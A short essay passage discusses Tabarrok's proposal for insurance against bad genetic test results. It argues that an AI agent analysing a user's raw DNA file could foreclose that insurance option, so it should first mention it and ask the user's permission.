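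Tabarrok wanted to make it illegal to take a test without this insurance, so that people couldn't wait for the result and buy only if it was bad. That would be hard to enforce now that DNA kits are sold online, and it would come too late for people who already have their results. The proposal doesn't seem to have led to an established market.

If such policies did go on sale, an agent could ruin its user's chance to buy one by being thorough. A user may have a raw DNA file from an ancestry test but never have calculated their disease risks. Once the agent calculates a polygenic score and reports it, the user can no longer honestly say they don't know their risks. A loyal agent would therefore mention the insurance and ask permission before analysing the file.
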